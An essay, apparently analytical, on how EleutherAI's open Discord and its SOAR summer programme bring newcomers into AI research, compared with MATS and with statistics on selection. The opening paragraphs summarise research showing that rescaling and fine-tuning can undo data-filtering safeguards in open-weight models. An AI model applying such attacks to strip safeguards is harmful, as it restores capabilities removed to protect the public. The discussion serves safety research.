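Rescaling closed the whole gap on the training questions and about 60% of it on the held-out ones. Rosati and colleagues concluded that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the models stored their weights. Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. They ran a short attack three times with plain gradient descent, and they note that other training algorithms need their own analysis. They also rescaled the filtered model to learn faster, but not the unfiltered model they compared it with. Still, an attacker can rescale a model with very little effort, so a safeguard that withstands one attack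 may fail against another.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) tried to strengthen filtering by also periodically training the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. Rescaling might reduce this advantage as well.

EleutherAI still says that the ability to study these models should not be restricted to "a handful of companies". ControlAI's proposed ban would cover the most powerful systems whether or not anyone published their weights. For models below that level, the case for release would be stronger if a safeguard survived determined attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested only models far smaller than the largest open-weight ones. When the paper came out, EleutherAI knew of no model provider that had described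 its filtering methods or how much text it removed.

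## Learning research without credentials on Discord, 2020 to 2026

EleutherAI opened its research channels as well as its models, so people with no degree in machine learning could watch researchers at work and sometimes join them. In its *FAQ*, parts of which date from October 2020, the group welcomed contributors of all experience levels but called the server "research-focused" and "not an educational one". Beginners could read along and talk about subjects they already knew, but they had to go to other servers for a basic explanation of how a transformer works. The server's current request that learners mostly observe is close to the original rule.

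### From reading a channel to leading a project

Newcomers started by reading. Someone who wanted to learn how to train a language model could follow a project's questions, failed runs and fixes in the order they happened.

Newcomers then looked for something to do. Early projects each had a leader and a few core contributors, and EleutherAI asked newcomers to speak to these people first. Members also posted open tasks on GitHub. A small task let a newcomer show that they could finish a job, and the project lost little if they didn't. Someone whose work ended up in a paper could become one of its authors, and by then they knew enough to suggest a project of their own.

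Phang and colleagues described roughly this order in 2022. They had seen people with little background in computer science and no knowledge of research become core contributors or project leaders "within a matter of weeks". They called this evidence anecdotal and did not name anyone.

### The reading groups

Reading groups were an easier place to begin, because newcomers only had to read something and talk about it. By early 2022 EleutherAI was running one for people new to alignment, with its own version of the Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Members of an interpretability group looked for new papers and invited their authors to present them, so beginners could ask the researchers questions directly.

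EleutherAI later called the reading groups probably its most notable success of that period. Its members' discussions of alignment had other results, including prizes in a contest for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge. EleutherAI published no attendance figures, and it is not known how many participants later joined a project.

Other Discord servers have similar groups. The Mechanistic Interpretability Group posted an open invitation, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group*, after 22 weeks of meetings. In it, the organisers said they shortlist four or five papers a week and let members vote. Authors sometimes come to answer questions.

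### Two students on the Pythia paper

Hailey Schoelkopf, whom Biderman and Tow met through BigScience, was studying computer science and mathematics at Yale. She became a research scientist at EleutherAI in September 2022, eight months before she finished her degree, according to her CV (Schoelkopf, 2024). She helped lead the Pythia project and trained its models on up to 256 chips. The first models came out in December 2022.

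In an interview with the Open Source Initiative, Hailey Schoelkopf said that she had got more deeply into AI research largely because BigScience and EleutherAI let outsiders take part, and that learning from more experienced people there had been crucial. In EleutherAI's 2023 retrospective, she partly credited luck, saying she had been in "just the right place at just the right time".

Mohammad Aflah Khan was an undergraduate in Delhi when he saw a tweet about the release of Pythia. He found a request in the project's code repository for help with a small task, testing the models for bias, and made his first contribution there. He told EleutherAI in 2023 that he then found researchers whose papers he admired "just hanging out" on the server, and decided to help with other projects. His bias tests were part of the Pythia paper's work on gender stereotypes, and his publication list shows him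 as the seventh of the paper's 13 authors.

Two years later, the fifth author, Kyle O'Brien, had progressed to lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's study of filtered training data.

Neither student was quite an outsider. Schoelkopf was at a famous university, and Khan had worked in a research lab since his second semester and had co-written a paper for a data-mining conference in 2022. They lacked research degrees, and a company might not have let them work on a large training run, but their cases can't show that people with no credentials at all are discovered through the server. The cases that might show it are harder to check. For instance, a member who goes by Orz wrote in the 2023 retrospective about arriving in search of an open-source programming assistant, knowing only older ways of processing text, and ending up in state-of-the-art research.

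### The first Summer of Open AI Research

By 2025 many people with no research experience were joining the server and offering to help, but EleutherAI had no organised way to bring them into projects. Members discussed this in the off-topic channel and decided to hold an event modelled on a hackathon. They called it the Summer of Open AI Research, or SOAR. The name does not refer to the company OpenAI.

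EleutherAI announced its *Summer of Open Science* on 7 July 2025, with little time to organise it and no budget. Applications were due by 21 July, and the programme would run through August. Researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and other organisations proposed 12 projects. The organisers expected about 100 applications and received over 500, more than twice the number of people EleutherAI now counts as active on its server each month. They accepted 142 after a review that EleutherAI called somewhat chaotic.

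Two projects stopped after the first week. At the end of the month, 99 participants, or 70% of those accepted, were still active. The organisers thought this was surprisingly good and expected to keep a smaller share in 2026.

Some teams carried on for months afterwards, and four papers had reached conference workshops by May 2026:

- a simple method for continuing a piece of piano music;
- a way to compress audio for language models that can listen;
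- a method for reducing a language model's false statements by watching its internal activations;
- a study of how badly models that handle both images and text understand where things are in a picture.

The third paper is the only one close to EleutherAI's work on interpretability and safety. The four papers have 27 authors in total, so even if all of them were participants rather than mentors, at most 19% of the people accepted published a paper through the programme in that time. EleutherAI says that most of the participants involved had never published before. More papers were under review, and other teams produced a website or a Python package.

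EleutherAI published comments from five SOAR participants. One said the programme had taught him to read papers critically and design experiments systematically. Another, who worked in industry, valued the contacts and a better understanding of academic research. Charles R. W. went straight to MATS, the alignment training programme. He thought he would have looked like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI" without SOAR.

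### What changed in 2026

The organisers admitted to "rookie mistakes" and said they had taken steps to avoid repeating them, but did not say what the mistakes were. The second edition, described in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, was also online, lasted five weeks, and had 16 projects and 18 named mentors. Each project listed its estimated weekly hours, a range for the number of participants and its expected results. Most also had preparation to do before the start. The teams gave short talks to one another during and at the end of the programme. EleutherAI has not published the 2025 project descriptions or number of mentors, so some of this may have existed that year too.

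One project asked one or two people to check Paulo and Belrose's finding about random seeds in sparse autoencoders, which a later study had disputed. Paulo asked them to train several autoencoders on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, compare their features using his original measure and others, and try to explain the disagreement. This is a good exercise for a beginner because the model is small, there are earlier results to compare with, and the question is still open.

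The projects advertised places for between 26 and 71 people, at most half the number accepted in 2025. The real figure was probably somewhat higher. For example, a project that connects a language model to astronomical data offered one or two places, but its paper has 14 authors, only five of them mentors. The paper was one of three from the 2026 programme that had reached workshops by the autumn.

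### Selective programmes that pay

MATS differs from SOAR on nearly every point. Its summer 2026 fellowship lasted 12 weeks. MATS says it gave fellows $15,000 and another $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals, travel and their own research manager. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and some fellows could stay on for six months or more.

Getting into MATS was much harder. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis apparently prepared for the programme's own staff, a language model screened 2,203 applications and graded those that passed. After 804 applicants applied to particular mentors, MATS made 126 offers.

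| | SOAR 2025 | SOAR 2026 | MATS, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One month, online | Five weeks, online | 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or online |
| Applications | Over 500 | Not published | 2,203 |
| Accepted | 142 (28% or less) | 26 to 71 places advertised | 126 offers (5.7%) |
| Mentors | Not published | 18 | About 100 |
| Pay | None | None advertised | $15,000 plus living costs |

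SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, falls between the two. It is part-time and remote, lasts three months, and offered over 130 mentored projects in spring 2026.

MATS has also published more about what its fellows did next. It counts over 160 papers from more than 500 researchers since late 2021, or about one paper for every three people. SOAR had one for every 25 people who finished in 2025. The comparison favours MATS because its fellows had more time and its early cohorts have had years to publish. MATS also says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. SOAR makes no such claim, and its projects include work on singing voices and drones because it isn't specifically trying to produce safety researchers.

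Alumni surveys can mislead when many people don't respond. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents to a survey of MATS's first four cohorts, or 56 people, were working on alignment. But only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) responded. If none of the alumni who didn't respond worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%.

A later survey suggests that MATS, like SOAR, helps people partly by giving them something to show. According to MATS, 32 alumni said the programme had given them better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. The respondents were mostly the engaged and successful alumni.

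### The limits of an unpaid apprenticeship

The evidence for SOAR is weaker still. The organisers report that participants who finished were satisfied, and the published comments are from people who benefited. The 43 people who stopped may have found a job, lost interest or had a mentor who never replied. How well SOAR worked depends a good deal on which of these was common, and EleutherAI has published nothing about why they stopped.

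Unpaid work also favours people who can afford it. The lightest project in 2026 needed six hours a week and two needed 20 to 30, which over five weeks comes to between 30 and 150 hours. A student on holiday who lives with their parents can manage 150 hours, but somebody with a full-time job and children probably cannot. EleutherAI wrote in 2023 that doing advanced AI research on top of a 40-hour week was unsustainable for most of its contributors. It says in *Building the Global Research Community* that it has distributed over $1 million to community projects, but not how much of that paid for anyone's time. MATS pays a stipend that works out at $1,250 a week, enough for many people to leave a job for the summer.

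The amount of supervision varied between projects. In 2026 two of SOAR's mentors each offered to supervise up to ten people alone, while Paulo mentored four projects and the astronomer Mike Smith another four. With 71 participants, SOAR would have had about four per mentor, compared with 1.2 at MATS. A good mentor can supervise four people for five weeks, but a participant who gets stuck in the second week and waits several days for an answer loses a large part of the programme.

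More people want to learn research than there are researchers willing to teach them for free. Lectures get around this because one researcher can teach a large audience at once, but nobody can review the code of more than a thousand beginners. Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, also has an open Discord community. Its free summer school in 2025 drew over 2,000 registrations, and more than 1,300 people attended the live sessions. Ahmad Anis, who had the idea for the school, describes his path in Cohere Labs' *From Showing Up to Leading*. He joined the server after seeing a tweet, volunteered to run guest talks for members in Asia, and by 2025 was first author of a workshop paper, a path much like Khan's.

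### Work written by AI tools

AI tools may make the shortage of mentors worse. A small contribution used to be decent evidence that a newcomer understood the project, because it took effort to produce. A language model can now write a plausible bug fix or a whole draft paper in minutes, and someone on the project still has to check it.

EleutherAI does not seem to have published a rule about research written largely by AI tools. At least one SOAR project in 2026 expected participants to be comfortable with AI coding assistants, so the programme does not forbid them. Other organisations have set limits. FlowingData (2026) reported that arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, would ban people for a year for submitting AI output they had not checked. LessWrong asks its members not to post unedited or lightly edited text from a language model. MATS seems to have had no clear policy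 for its 2026 applicants. A second unsigned analysis, MATS (2026), found that reviewers were in effect marking down applications that appeared to be partly AI-written, and recommended an explicit rule.

### Does selection miss good researchers?

The strongest case for open entry would be that it finds people whom programmes like MATS turn away, and there is some reason to think it could. In the second MATS analysis, everything in an application together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test helped predict who got in, but in three successive cohorts it had almost no relation to those ratings.

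This is weaker evidence than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who had been good enough to get in. If a score has correlation r with later performance among all applicants, its correlation among those admitted is

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the spread of scores among the admitted divided by the spread among everyone. Suppose a programme took the top 5.7% on a single score and the scores followed a bell curve. Then u would be about 0.38, and a correlation of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.21. MATS used many criteria, so the effect on any one test should be smaller, and a correlation near zero still suggests that the coding test was a poor guide. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

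A programme could find out how many good researchers its selection misses by scoring every applicant, admitting some of the low scorers by lottery, and asking people who had not seen the scores to judge everyone's work. Suppose that 100 of 500 applicants clear the bar and 10% of them would become good researchers, against 3% of the other 400. Selection would then miss 12 of the 22 good researchers. But mentors would have to supervise about 33 low scorers to find one of them, compared with ten high scorers. A public server reduces this burden somewhat, because people who read the channels take up none of a mentor's time until they offer to do something.

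To show whether SOAR itself helps, the organisers would need to run a separate lottery among applicants with similar scores. If 10% of people would publish a paper anyway and the programme raised that to 20%, they would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than they accepted in 2025, so they would have to combine two or three summers.

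EleutherAI could get weaker evidence more quickly by asking everyone who applied in 2025, including the 43 who dropped out and the 350 or more it turned down, what they are doing now and which programmes had rejected them before. If selective programmes had earlier rejected many of the participants who are now doing research, that would be the first real sign that open entry finds people whom selection misses.
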